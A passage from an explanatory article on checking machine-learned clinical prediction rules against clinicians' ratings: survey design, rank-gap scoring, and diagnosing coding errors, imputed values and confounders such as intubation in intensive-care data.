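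The printed rules were the model's top five for each disease, so high scores are less surprising than they would be for randomly chosen rules. The rank correlation between the rules' weights in the model and the doctors' scores was 0.53 for heart disease, 0.34 for oesophageal cancer and 0.48 for cauda equina syndrome. All three were higher than for any of the six comparison models. The paper calls this correlation "causality", but it measures only how far the model's weights match the doctors' opinions.

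A question about risk can also give misleading answers if the raters have different patients in mind from those in the data. *Comparing Humans and Algorithms in Feature Ranking* (Hanselle, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023) examines a COVID-19 score that medical experts had agreed on without using the data. The experts gave their maximum of three points for contact with an infected person, but among the 696 patients tested, those who reported contact were slightly less likely to be infected. The paper suggests that people who knew of a contact came for a test even without symptoms. The experts may have been right about the general population, but the data covered only people who came for testing. A survey question should therefore state who is in the data and how they came to be included.

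### Whom to ask, and how many

The raters in the adult mortality study worked in San Francisco, while the records came from Boston. They probably knew little about how the Boston hospital recorded its data, so they judged the rules by general medical knowledge. That helps expose local quirks that the hospital's own staff may take for granted, but it makes the quirks harder to explain.

Digitale and colleagues surveyed staff from the two units that supplied their data. Those staff knew the patients, but they also belonged to the teams that decided when to remove the tubes, so ratings that matched the data may just have reflected their own practice. Staff from the second unit could also take part, so the external test set was not entirely independent of the raters.

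Answers in the child extubation study differed by role and years of experience, so the groups ranked the rules slightly differently. Eight of the 25 raters had worked in paediatric intensive care for more than ten years and six for less than three. When Digitale and colleagues used only the attending physicians, who make the final decision to extubate, 8 of the 11 most disputed rules stayed the same, and the repaired models performed about as well as before. This is reassuring, but attending physicians made up almost half of the full panel, so some overlap was inevitable. The panel had four nurses and two respiratory therapists, too few to show much about how those professions differ from doctors.

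The number of raters matters because individuals vary. In *Medical Experts' Agreement on Risk Assessment Based on All Possible Combinations*, 11 experts rated combinations of COVID-19 predictors. Their individual judgements varied noticeably even though their overall agreement was substantial. The uncertainty in an average rating, its standard error, is

standard deviation of the ratings / √(number of raters)

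For the rule in the table above, the standard deviation was 0.65 points, so the standard error with 25 raters is 0.13. With the same spread, it would be 0.17 for 15 raters and 0.38 for three, which is large on a five-point scale.

Raters disagree about some rules more than others. Among the 11 most disputed rules in the child extubation study, the raters agreed most closely about children who needed a high concentration of oxygen (a standard deviation of 0.29). They differed most (1.06) about a subgroup with one good sign, low ventilator pressures, and one bad sign, almost no leg movement. Averaging the ratings of a large panel reduces the effect of such differences, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that most of the panel shares.

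When there are too many rules for busy clinicians to rate, the analyst can infer some answers from others. The COVID-19 experts had 1,536 combinations to cover, but each rated only 368 on average, and an algorithm deduced the rest. However, deduction misses any exceptions that the expert would have noticed when rating those combinations.

### Blinding, order and the choice of answers

Clinicians should give their rating before they see a subgroup's empirical risk. Once they know the risk, they can start looking for reasons why it is right, as the pneumonia doctors did. None of the four studies compared blinded with unblinded raters, so the case for blinding rests on this reasoning alone.

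Showing the rules in random order reduces the effects of tiredness and of comparisons between neighbouring rules. A rater who has just seen a very sick subgroup may underestimate how sick the next one is. If each rater gets a different order, such errors fall on different rules and partly cancel out when the ratings are averaged.

Neither five-point survey offered a "don't know" option, so the obvious choice for a clinician who couldn't tell was the middle answer, "no difference". But that answer is a definite claim that the subgroup has average risk. One disputed rule in the child extubation study described children whose tube had not been placed on a day of surgery and whose ventilator settings were close to average. The raters agreed fairly closely on "no difference", and Digitale and colleagues conclude that the clinicians did not consider the rule predictive. Clinicians who had no idea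 could have given the same answers. The method gives more weight to a disagreement with the data when the raters agree among themselves, so shared uncertainty can count as a firm opinion.

The survey could also ask raters how confident they are, but a confidence rating is no substitute for a "don't know" option, because clinicians can be reasonably confident and still disagree. In *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*, a study of diabetes prevention, seven clinicians judged the risk of an 84-year-old woman who went on to develop diabetes within a year. Four called her risk minor, two moderate and one major, and five of the seven were somewhat or fairly confident. Her outcome doesn't establish who was right, since some people at low risk do develop diabetes.

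Clinicians' reasons for their ratings take longer to collect than the ratings themselves, and the two main studies had to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. Digitale and colleagues speculated about why clinicians and data disagreed. Gennatas and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the clinicians' answers, which suggested that the oxygen ratio had influenced those answers most. Asking clinicians for a line of free text would have given more direct evidence. To save time, the analyst could ask for reasons only on the most disputed rules, after collecting all the ratings.

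### How "hours intubated" may have misled its raters

The rule with an empirical risk of zero produced the largest disagreement in the child extubation study. The clinicians expected its subgroup, shown in the table above, to do well. Digitale and colleagues think the raters may have misunderstood "12 hours intubated", which meant only that the child was on a ventilator at that point. Half of the intubations in the training data lasted more than four days. The raters may have assumed that staff considered the child ready to come off the ventilator after only 12 hours, and such a child probably has healthy lungs and a good chance of success.

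The selection of patients made the misunderstanding worse. The study excluded intubations of less than 24 hours, many of which were probably for surgery or other procedures. Every child in this subgroup therefore had at least 12 more hours on the ventilator ahead, and could have counted as a success only by coming off it very soon after the 24-hour mark. A clinician thinking of all ventilated children would have expected far more successes.

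The wording could also mislead raters. In the data, a child whom nobody tried to extubate counted the same as one whose extubation failed, so a rater who asked herself "Would it work if we tried?" was answering a different question. It would have been clearer to ask how likely it was that staff would have removed the tube 12 hours later and not have to put it back within 48 hours.

Long periods on the ventilator caused the opposite disagreement. For two subgroups with median ventilation times of 412 and 612 hours, clinicians rated the chance of success much lower than the data suggested. Digitale and colleagues think the clinicians gave ventilation time too much weight, because most children eventually come off the ventilator and a long time on it does not always make failure more likely.

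A trial run might have caught these problems. *Development and validation of data quality rules in administrative health data* started with one, in which the panel reviewed five rules and discussed anything confusing. The panel had five physicians from different fields and two specialists in medical coding, who are better placed than most doctors to notice that a recorded value does not mean what it appears to mean. The members then rated the rules on a nine-point scale in two independent rounds, and met for two days to discuss why they disagreed and decide which rules to keep.

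Two days of meetings take far more of clinicians' time than a 20-minute survey, and discussion doesn't necessarily improve the ratings. Hanselle and colleagues compared rankings of COVID-19 symptoms by individual lay people with rankings agreed in groups of three, and the two led to very similar predictions. Clinicians may gain more from discussion because they have specialist knowledge to share. The analyst should still save their independent ratings before the discussion, because a persuasive colleague can change a panel's answers without making them more accurate.

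## Measuring how far clinicians and data disagree

After the survey, each rule has an empirical risk, such as 8%, and an average rating from the clinicians, such as 4.4 out of 5. Subtracting one from the other would be meaningless because they are on different scales, so expert-augmented machine learning compares ranks instead.

### The rank gap

The analyst ranks the rules by empirical risk, starting with 1 for the lowest, and then ranks them in the same direction by the clinicians' average rating. The rank gap is

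rank gap = rank by empirical risk − rank by clinician-assessed risk

The gap is negative when clinicians think the subgroup's risk is higher, relative to the other rules, than the data suggest, and positive when they think it is lower. A rule with a large gap in either direction is discordant.

The sign of a published gap is worth checking before reusing it. The 2019 preprint by Gennatas and colleagues defines the gap as data rank minus clinician rank in the results, but as clinician rank minus data rank in the methods. Its table of disputed rules uses the first definition. For example, a rule whose risk clinicians rated higher than the data indicated has a gap of −49.

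The direction of the rating scale also matters. In the child extubation study the outcome was desirable, so a negative gap means that clinicians expected a better chance of success than the data showed. A rating of 1 meant a "much higher" chance of success, so the lowest average rating had to receive the highest rank. Without this reversal, clinicians and data would appear to disagree about almost every rule.

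This example uses five invented rules that predict death. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much the clinicians' ratings of each rule varied.

| Rule | Mortality | Data rank | Mean rating | Clinician rank | Rank gap | SD | Gap / SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 8% | 2 | 4.4 | 4 | −2 | 0.6 | −3.3 |
| C | 12% | 3 | 2.8 | 2 | +1 | 1.1 | +0.9 |
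| D | 19% | 4 | 3.4 | 3 | +1 | 0.8 | +1.25 |
| E | 30% | 5 | 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Clinicians expected many deaths in group B, but few occurred in the data. C and D also have gaps, but only because the clinicians ranked B two places higher than it ranks in the data, which pushed C and D down one place each. Without B, the two rankings are identical.

One misplaced rule matters less in a longer list, because it can shift each of the others by only one place. But tree-based methods often produce several versions of the same rule. In the adult mortality study, two of the six most negative gaps, both −47, belonged to rules that used the same five variables with similar limits. If a single fault misplaced 20 such rules, it could shift a sound rule by up to 20 places. To check for this, the analyst can remove the most discordant group of similar rules and rank the rest again.

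The size of a gap also depends on the number of rules. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average gap, ignoring sign, would be about a third of the number of rules. That is 42 places for the 126 rules in the adult mortality study and 15 for the 46 rules in the child extubation study, so a gap of 15 is small in the first study but quite large in the second.

### Dividing by the spread of the ratings

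A gap is more convincing if the clinicians agreed with one another. Both studies therefore use a second version of the score, which divides the gap by the SD of the ratings. These six rules from Digitale and colleagues show the effect:

| Subgroup | Data rank | Clinician rank | Rank gap | SD | Gap / SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator for 12 hours | 1 | 43 | −42 | 0.65 | −65.1 |
| Tube not placed on a day of surgery, ventilator settings near average | 17 | 32 | −15 | 0.41 | −36.7 |
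| High concentration of oxygen | 22 | 13 | +9 | 0.29 | +31.2 |
| Low ventilator pressures, almost no leg movement | 11 | 33 | −22 | 1.06 | −20.8 |
| High ventilator pressure 8–12 hours earlier | 4 | 10 | −6 | 0.33 | −18.1 |
| On a ventilator for a median of 412 hours | 32 | 17 | +15 | 0.83 | +18.0 |

The rule about surgery has a gap of 15 places and scores 36.7, ignoring the sign. The rule about leg movement has a larger gap, 22 places, but scores only 20.8 because the raters were divided. A gap of six places scores slightly more than one of 15. A rule with a modest gap can therefore rank at the top of the list if the raters agree closely.

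That happened with the surgery rule. The raters answered "no difference", but the rule's clinician rank was 32 out of 46, well above the middle, because they had been more pessimistic about 31 other rules. If the children's chance of success really was average, the raters were right, but the rule could still have a gap of −15. The analyst should look at the average rating and the actual risk before treating such a gap as a disagreement.

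Dividing by the SD causes other problems. Ratings near the end of a scale have little room to vary. On a five-point scale, the SD can reach 2 when the average is 3, but cannot exceed 0.87 when the average is 4.8. Rules that clinicians consider very dangerous or very safe therefore tend to get higher scores for the same gap. If all the raters give the same rating, which can easily happen with a panel of three, the SD is zero and the score is undefined.

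One penalty formula in the adult mortality study avoids this by adding four times the largest SD of any rule to the denominator. In the five-rule example, B would then score 0.40, C 0.18 and D 0.19 (ignoring signs). These scores are almost in proportion to the original gaps, so the spread of the ratings would hardly affect the order.

The scaled score also has no natural unit, because it divides a number of places by a number of rating points. A score of 36.7 isn't a number of standard errors and doesn't give the probability that the disagreement arose by chance, even though it looks like a very strong statistical result.

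### What ranks leave out

Ranks don't show how large the differences in risk are. If 20 rules have mortalities between 10% and 11%, a rule could move 19 places within that group when its risk changes by only one percentage point. A large error at the top of the list may not show at all. Rule E is the riskiest in both rankings, so its gap would be zero even if clinicians expected 60% of its patients to die instead of 30%.

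Ranks also don't show how uncertain the mortality estimate is in a small subgroup. Rule B has a gap of −2 whether it covers 5,000 patients, of whom 400 died, or 50 patients, of whom four died. The 95% interval for its mortality is about 7.3% to 8.8% in the first case and 3.2% to 18.8% in the second, where its true data rank could be anything from 1 to 3.

This is a serious problem in smaller studies. Ge, Digitale and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting post–liver transplant outcomes in patients with acute-on-chronic liver failure*, used the method on 1,384 patients whose long-standing liver disease had suddenly worsened. About 11% of them died within a year of the transplant. The training set had 841 patients, so a rule that covered a tenth of them would include about nine deaths if those patients had average risk. The interval around that risk would be roughly 6% to 19%.

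Ties are common because averages of whole-number ratings can take only a limited number of values. Fifteen clinicians using a five-point scale can produce 61 different averages, too few to give each of 126 rules its own. Tied rules should share the average of the ranks they occupy. Some software instead ranks them in the order they appear in the file, which creates gaps that the ratings don't support. The three experts in the instability alert study could produce only seven different averages for 389 rules. More than 50 rules would share each average if they were spread evenly, so ranks based on those scores would mean very little.

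No version of the gap can reveal a mistake that clinicians and data share. If doctors also rated asthmatic patients with pneumonia as low risk, the gap for the asthma rule would be close to zero. If the clinicians all make the same mistake and it is absent from the data, a gap appears, but dividing by the SD makes the clinicians look more trustworthy than they are. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that experts' input doesn't help if the experts share a bias.

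Experts do share such habits. Dean, in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, compared human experts with machine-learning models in predicting readmission among transplant patients. The experts relied mainly on fixed characteristics, while the models also picked up changing patterns of risk. A panel with that habit could agree closely about a rule based on a recent trend and still be wrong.

### Comparing risks directly

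The simplest addition to the rank gap is to check the direction of the disagreement. Suppose that overall mortality in the five-rule example is 12%. The clinicians' average rating for B is well above the neutral 3, but its mortality of 8% is below average, so the two point in opposite directions. C's rating of 2.8 fits its average mortality of 12%, and D's rating of 3.4 fits its mortality of 19%. The check therefore flags B, the one real disagreement, but not C and D, which B had displaced in the ranking.

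A fuller comparison needs a different survey question, such as "Out of 100 patients like these, how many would die?" The analyst can then calculate the difference between the average answer and the observed mortality, with an interval around it. Suppose the clinicians' average estimate for B is 15%, with a standard error of two percentage points, which is seven points above the observed 8%. If the subgroup has 5,000 patients, the 95% interval for that difference is about 3 to 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 patients, the interval is about −1 to 15 points, and the data are compatible with no disagreement.

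The drawback is that people may be better at ranking groups than at estimating percentages. Dean found that experts overestimated risk on average compared with the models. If clinicians did the same here, nearly every rule would appear discordant. The analyst could subtract the average overestimate before comparing individual rules and report it separately, since comparing ranks would not reveal it.

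If the survey has already taken place, the analyst can plot the average ratings against the empirical risks and fit a line through the points. Each rule's distance from the line measures disagreement and keeps the size of the differences, although a few very discordant rules can pull the line towards them.

Resampling can give the rank gap a confidence interval. The analyst draws patients and raters at random with replacement, recalculates both rankings, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of a rule's gaps includes zero, the evidence that the rule is discordant is weak. In data like the child extubation study's, the analyst must draw all of a child's four-hour periods together, because periods from the same child resemble one another.

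### Thresholds for calling a rule discordant

The published studies draw the line in different places:

| Study | Measure | Threshold | Rules beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gennatas and colleagues | Rank gap | Outside the central 90% of gaps | About 12 of 126 |
| Digitale and colleagues | Gap / SD | Several cut-offs, based on a histogram | 1 to 11 of 46 |
| Ge and colleagues | Rank gap, ignoring the sign | Largest quarter | About 5 of 20 for death within a year |

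The range that Gennatas and colleagues call a 90% confidence interval is the middle 90% of the observed gaps, so about a tenth of the rules will always fall outside it, however closely clinicians and data agree. This is a reasonable way to decide which rules to investigate first, but it can't show how many are faulty. To build their models, the researchers instead sorted the absolute gaps into five histogram bins and left out one bin after another. The bin with the closest agreement held 53 of the 126 rules.

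For each of three outcomes, Ge and colleagues removed the quarter of the rules on which clinicians' judgement and the data differed most. They had 20 rules for death within a year, 18 for death within 90 days and six for readmission, so they could remove only one or two of the readmission rules. Removing a fixed share discards sound rules when there are few real disagreements and keeps faulty ones when there are many.

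The two rankings in the liver study may also have measured different things. Its 15 liver specialists rated how strongly they thought each rule was associated with the outcome, but the paper also describes these ratings as the rule's importance. A rule that identifies very safe patients may be important even though its empirical risk is low. A specialist who rated importance would score it highly, and the rule would appear discordant even though nobody disagreed about the risk.

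Digitale and colleagues looked for breaks in the distribution of scores. The most discordant rule scored 65.1, far above the next at 37.7. Scores dropped clearly again after the fifth rule, from 31.2 to 22.0. But the eighth and ninth rules scored 18.1 and 18.0, so a cut between them would have been arbitrary. They tried cut-offs after 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 11 rules and reported the results for all of them, so readers can see how much the choice mattered.

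The instability alert study used no rank gap. Wang and colleagues excluded rules that had both low accuracy and the lowest expert score, which are poor by both measures. A rule that fits the records well but contradicts clinical knowledge would pass this test, although a large rank gap would flag it for the analyst.

An analyst can better judge whether a gap is large by splitting the raters at random into two halves and ranking the rules separately for each. The differences between the two rankings show how far rules move just because different clinicians answered. If rules often move ten places between the halves, a ten-place gap between clinicians and data is unremarkable. Rankings from half a panel vary more than rankings from the full panel, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the noise.

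### Overall agreement

In the child extubation study, a straight line relating the clinicians' average ratings to the empirical risks accounted for 66% of the variation (R-squared 0.66, a correlation of about 0.81). On the whole, the clinicians ranked the subgroups in an order similar to that of their empirical risks.

A single rule can change R-squared a great deal when there are few rules. In the five-rule example, R-squared is 0.46 with rule B and 0.99 without it. One rule among 46 has less influence, but the child extubation study's R-squared would very probably be higher without the 12-hour ventilation rule. R-squared also tends to be higher when the rules cover a wide range of risks, because clinicians can easily tell the sickest patients from the healthiest. The correlations in *CRTRE* are not comparable because they concern the rules' weights instead of the patients' risk.

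Gennatas and colleagues checked overall agreement by dividing their rules into fifths according to the clinicians' ratings. Average mortality rose from each fifth to the next, which suggests that the clinicians understood the task and knew broadly which patients were in danger. But each fifth contained about 25 rules, and averaging over that many can hide a large disagreement about a single rule, even one that clinicians and data ranked 49 places apart.

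## Finding out whether the rule or the clinician is wrong

A large rank gap needs explaining, but it doesn't show whether the rule or the clinicians are wrong. In the adult mortality study, some disputed rules depended on miscoded or filled-in values, while for others the clinicians seem to have misjudged the risk. Deleting all the disputed rules would have removed the errors, but also sound information about kidney and liver failure.

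Clinicians may dispute a rule with five conditions because of only one of them. To find it, the analyst can remove each condition in turn and see what changes. *Understanding the complexity of sepsis mortality prediction via rule discovery and analysis* (Wu, Huang and Chang, 2021) applies this method to rules that predict death from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It compares p-values, which depend partly on subgroup size, so the change in the subgroup's risk is a better guide here. If removing a condition moves the risk towards what clinicians expected, the analyst should check that variable first.

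### Six checks, in order

1. Coding: find out what each recorded value means, including zeros, extreme values and whatever staff enter when they can't take a measurement.
2. Missing values: count how many of the subgroup's values were missing and what the analysts put in their place. Then recalculate the risk using only patients with real measurements.
3. Support: count the patients and the outcomes, and calculate an interval around the risk.
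4. Treatment: ask what staff did for these patients, and whether they did it sooner or more often than for others.
5. Splitting: divide the subgroup by the suspected confounder and calculate the risk in each part.
6. Another place or time: recalculate the rule's risk on records from a different hospital or period.

The coding check comes first because a coding error can invalidate every later result. The first three checks need only the existing records and someone who knows the database. The fourth needs clinicians who know the ward, the fifth often needs a variable that nobody extracted, and the sixth needs new data.

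A coding check can turn up suspect values, such as those in the ranges of the adult mortality study's disputed rules. In three of the rules the lowest heart rate is zero, which could mean a cardiac arrest or an error. In another, the oxygen ratio reaches 2,223.8, several times what healthy lungs can produce. This could happen if the patient was breathing extra oxygen when staff took the blood sample, but the record showed ordinary air.

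The study could also isolate coding problems by comparing MIMIC-II with MIMIC-III, which contains the MIMIC-II patients with some variables recoded. The distribution of heart rates differs between the two versions. If a rule's risk changes from one version to the other, the cause must be the coding, because the patients are the same.

### The coma scores of patients with breathing tubes

One disputed rule described patients with a coma score of 8 or lower, a fast heart rate, low urea (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail) and a good oxygen ratio. Clinicians ranked its risk 43 places higher than it ranked in the data. This was reasonable because a coma score that low normally means deep unconsciousness.

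But staff can't fully assess the responsiveness of a patient with a breathing tube, and MIMIC-II held the lowest possible score for such patients. The database's managers confirmed this when Gennatas and colleagues wrote to them. The study's data had no variable for intubation, so the researchers reconstructed the same group of patients from MIMIC-III and split them:

| Patients | Number | Mortality |
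|---|---|---|
| Coma score below 8, not intubated | 1,236 | 28% |
| Intubated | 6,493 | 19% |

With groups this large, chance can't explain the difference. If all the intubated patients had the lowest score, they made up 84% of the two groups combined and pulled the overall mortality down to about 20%. The clinicians were thinking of comatose patients, but most of the patients recorded with that score were intubated. Three other disputed rules also included patients with the lowest scores, so the same miscoding probably affected those rules.

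The database's managers had already mentioned the coding briefly in their instructions for calculating another severity score, but most researchers who used the data had ignored it. The team asked about the coding because of the clinicians' ratings.

*Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission* (2024) reports that MIMIC typically gives a coma score of 15, the best possible, to otherwise neurologically intact patients whom staff can't assess because of sedation or ventilation, the opposite of what Gennatas and colleagues found in MIMIC-II. The paper adds that most hospitals have no uniform practice, so a sedated patient may have any score from 3 to 15, depending on who entered it. In the trauma registry behind *Interpreting traumatic brain injury severity* (2025), patients who arrived intubated or sedated usually had the lowest value on each part of the scale. A rule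 about low coma scores can therefore describe different patients in each hospital, even when the variable has the same name.

### The oxygen ratio that nobody had measured

Two other rules described patients with a high oxygen ratio, a sign of healthy lungs, using thresholds of 336.67 and 342.31. Clinicians expected few of these patients to die, but more died than they expected.

Both thresholds lie just above 332.6, the mean that the analysts had filled in for the 54% of patients without a measurement, so the rules excluded all of those patients. Of the patients without a measurement, 6% were intubated, compared with 60% of those with one. A rule that appeared to select patients with healthy lungs was therefore also selecting intubated patients.

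Splitting the patients above 336.67 confirmed this. Mortality was 13% among the intubated and 4.6% among the rest. The risk of a mixed subgroup is the average of its parts, weighted by their size:

(0.60 × 13%) + (0.40 × 4.6%) = 9.6%

This is close to the 10% recorded for one of the two rules. The clinicians' expectation was right for patients without a tube.

Intubation was a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both a rule's variables and the outcome. It made a low coma score look safer than it is, because most patients with that score were sedated rather than comatose, and a high oxygen ratio look more dangerous than it is, because the patients whose ratio was measured were sicker. Doctors intubate the patients who are already in most danger, so the figures of 13% and 4.6% don't mean that a breathing tube nearly triples the risk of death.

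A model can infer a variable that was left out of its data. Gennatas and colleagues could predict from the other variables whether a patient was intubated, with 97% accuracy. Any model trained on these records could do the same, including a black-box model. For help in interpreting the second finding, the researchers credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, who pointed out that oxygen ratios are not missing at random and that filling in the missing ones with the mean distorts the risk near that value.

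### Where the clinicians seem to have erred

Two disputed rules covered patients with a median age of about 81 and good coma scores. Clinicians ranked the risk of these two groups 48 and 44 places higher than it ranked in the data. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that clinicians overestimated the danger of old age, and that being over 80 does not automatically raise the risk of death in intensive care if the patient's condition is otherwise good.

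This has some support from a separate study, *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* (Boeck, Pargger and colleagues, 2023), which followed 961 patients in five European intensive care units. Each extra year of age multiplied the odds of death within 28 days by 1.02, so 20 extra years multiplied them by about 1.5. Kidney disease multiplied them by 2.3. Clinicians have also had little research on the very old to learn from. *Prognosticating the outcome of intensive care in older patients* (2024) found only five original studies in ten years that built prediction models for this group, excluding database studies, studies of single diseases and the reviewers' own work.

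However, the verdict on old age is less certain than it looks. The median oxygen ratio in both rules is exactly 332.6, the value used to fill in missing measurements, so many of these patients had no measurement and were probably not intubated. The clinicians may have pictured a typical 81-year-old in intensive care, while the 81-year-olds in the data were well enough not to need the test. Recalculating the risk for patients with a measured ratio would show how much of the disagreement remains. Doctors may also admit only their fitter elderly patients to intensive care, in which case the low mortality would not apply to those they turn away.

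The evidence that the clinicians were wrong is stronger for urea and bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails. In four rules, they ranked the risk of patients with high values too low, twice by 37 places. One of these subgroups had low blood pressure and a median urea of 44, compared with about 15 in several other disputed rules. The patients were mostly awake, which may have reassured the clinicians. Earlier research had linked both substances to mortality. Boeck and colleagues found that dialysis, which takes over from failing kidneys, was the best single predictor of death. It multiplied the odds by 3.4, and liver disease multiplied them by 2.4. When a rule fits known physiology and results from other hospitals, the analyst should keep it despite the clinicians' ratings.

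### A rule on which both sides have an excuse

The most disputed rule in the child extubation study covered children who had been on a ventilator for 12 hours. The rule's empirical risk was zero, but clinicians had expected these children to do well. The clinicians can be excused because the question was easy to misread.

A group's observed rate may differ from its true rate by chance. If none of the *n* patients in a group has an outcome, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper limit of a 95% interval. That limit is 3% for 100 children and 30% for ten. The rates of 20% and 40% in the two test sets could come from as few as five children in each set.

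The test sets somewhat favour the clinicians. The study had 1,089 successful extubations and 56,378 four-hour periods, so the average chance of success was about 2% if each success counted in only one period. Both 20% and 40% are far above that. The analyst should distrust the zero, reword the question and ask the clinicians again. Digitale and colleagues used the clinicians' consensus as the standard when building their models, but acknowledge that the data may have been closer to the truth for some rules.

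### How accurate clinicians' estimates are

How far to trust the clinicians depends partly on how well they judge risk in general, which researchers assess by discrimination and calibration. AUC measures discrimination, which is whether clinicians gave higher risk estimates to the patients who died than to those who survived. Calibration is whether the estimated percentages match the proportion of patients who died.

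Clinicians are fairly good at distinguishing patients who will survive from those who will die. In the study by Boeck and colleagues, a nurse, a junior doctor and an attending physician each estimated every patient's chance of surviving 28 days. The AUC was 0.74 for nurses, 0.78 for junior doctors and 0.75 for attending physicians, while models that combined all the measured predictors reached 0.67 to 0.72. However, the clinicians' estimates were poorly calibrated. When they put the chance of survival between 0% and 60%, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher than they had estimated.

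Surgeons show the same pattern. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies with 33,657 patients. The surgeons' AUCs for death soon after an operation ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, but they overestimated deaths in all but one of the studies where this could be calculated, typically predicting 1.5 to 2.2 times the true number. Scoring tools generally did better than surgeons, and combining the two worked best.

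Some of this pessimism may come from how the question was worded. In one of the reviewed studies, surgeons estimated the risk of death without being given a time frame. Their average estimate was 1.64 times the death rate at 30 days but only 0.76 times the rate at one year. The outcome in the adult mortality study was death in hospital, so its raters may similarly have overestimated the risk from old age if they were thinking of deaths after discharge.

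In emergency departments, how well clinicians perform relative to scores and models depends on which score or model they are compared with and what they can see. *Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.84 for nurses and 0.83 for doctors in predicting critical illness within three days, compared with 0.64 to 0.69 for standard scores. But in *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction* (van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues, 2021), four doctors assessed 100 sepsis patients using only a simulated health record, without seeing the patients. The doctors reached an AUC of 0.74, and a machine-learning model reached 0.85.

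Clinicians who rate rules see even less, often just three to five variables. Among the surgical studies, the two with the worst calibration, one too optimistic and the other too pessimistic, both used written case descriptions. Results from the bedside may therefore overstate how well clinicians can judge a rule. But a survey averages many raters' answers, which removes some individual error. None of these studies tested judgements about subgroups, so they offer only indirect evidence.

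General pessimism has little effect on the rank gap because it doesn't change the order of the rules, but an error about one characteristic, such as age, does. Boeck and colleagues also compared staff estimates with a standard severity score. Among patients staff had put in the same risk group, those with a better score survived more often. Where the two assessments conflicted, the outcome was uncertain, so neither should automatically take precedence.

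### When the data record clinicians' decisions

Some rules predict well because they detect what clinicians already think. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues' *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using patients' basic details, information about the hospital, and first-day charges. The charges showed which tests and drugs doctors had ordered, but not the test results or vital signs. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records from two other hospitals.

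An order for a troponin test, for example, indicates that a doctor suspects a heart attack. If the result is normal, the doctor may rule one out, but a model that uses only the order will still rate the patient as high risk. Such a rule can also fail when doctors change their habits, for instance if a hospital starts ordering the test for everyone. The treatment check should therefore cover tests and the reasons staff ordered them.

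In the child extubation study, the outcome depends partly on a staff decision, because periods in which nobody tried to remove the tube counted as failures. Among the 940 intubations in the training data, staff tried to remove the tube for good in 804 cases, and only 88 of those attempts (11%) failed. In the second hospital, 8 of 209 attempts failed (4%). Whether a four-hour period counted as a success or a failure therefore depended mostly on when staff chose to try removing the tube.

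That choice depends on more than the child's condition. Digitale and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors extubated only 66% of the children who passed a breathing trial, and the most common reason for waiting was the doctor's preference. Time of day and staffing probably matter too, but the model had no data on them. The researchers had the model predict the outcome 12 hours ahead so that it would not simply detect preparations for removing the tube, but this doesn't separate the child's readiness from the doctor's decision. Training only on attempted extubations would have separated them but left too little data.

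An analyst can still check individual rules by separating failed attempts from cases in which nobody tried. Suppose a rule covers 200 periods, of which 20 ended in success, 2 in a failed attempt and 178 in no attempt. The recorded success rate is 10%, but 91% of the attempts (20 of 22) succeeded. A clinician who says that these children have a good chance may be right about the attempts, because the 10% largely reflects how rarely staff tried. The 91% might not apply to the other children, because staff presumably chose the ones who looked ready.

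In the instability alert study, expert opinion is part of the outcome, because experts decided which falls in blood pressure or blood oxygen counted as events. Wang and colleagues counted 4,608 events in Guangzhou, including 1,034 circulatory and 181 respiratory events with no recorded treatment. When experts later approved a rule that predicted these events well, their agreement with the data was partly agreement with other experts.

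### False rules that everyone expects

The rank gap can't reveal a mistake that clinicians and data share, so the faulty coma scores could have gone unnoticed. If the intubated patients in Boston had died as often as the comatose ones, at 28%, the scores would have been just as wrong, but the gap would probably have been small and nobody would have written to the database's managers. The rule could then have failed in a hospital that gives sedated patients a score of 15.

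Comparing rules with published research has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues derived their sepsis rules from the MIMIC-III database and supported the top ten with 24 publications. Five of the ten rules use the coma score. The publications show that low scores usually go with a higher risk, but they can't show whether the scores in this database were correct. In the paper's own table of patients, those who died have a better average coma score than the survivors (11 against 9) and a lower bilirubin (1.8 against 3.5), which is the reverse of what the rules imply. The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped the columns, an error that the literature could not reveal.

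For the same reason, a review that finds nothing wrong gives only weak reassurance. Digitale and colleagues reviewed the rules and the rank gaps, found no major problems in their data, and say this reinforces trust in the model.

The analyst can catch more of these faults by checking the coding and missing values of every variable, whether or not its rules are in dispute. A random sample of the undisputed rules should also go through all six checks. If a tenth of those rules are faulty, a sample of 20 has a nearly 90% chance of including at least one faulty rule. People who enter or code the data should help with these checks, because they know things about the records that doctors on a survey panel may not.

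### From finding to action

| Finding | Likely source of the error | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded value doesn't mean what its label implies | Data | Correct the coding and derive the rules again |
| Filled-in values decide who belongs to the subgroup | Data | Mark missing values as missing and derive the rules again |
| Very few patients or outcomes | Unclear | Collect more data or drop the rule |
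| Treatment lowered the subgroup's risk, as with asthma | Use of the rule | Keep the rule out of decisions about that treatment |
| Splitting by a confounder brings the data into line with the clinicians | Data | Add the confounder as a variable |
| The outcome depends on whether staff chose to act | Definition of the outcome | Redefine it, or present the model as a forecast of staff decisions |
| Raters misunderstood the question | Survey | Reword the question and ask again |
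| The data pass every check and the rule holds elsewhere | Clinicians | Keep the rule and show them the evidence |
| No check explains the gap | Unknown | Reduce the rule's influence and record the doubt |

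## Repairing or removing a rule

The right repair depends on why the rule is discordant. Deleting a rule doesn't correct a coding error, for example, and correcting the data doesn't help if the raters misread the question. The main options are as follows:

| Repair | When it fits | What to redo afterwards |
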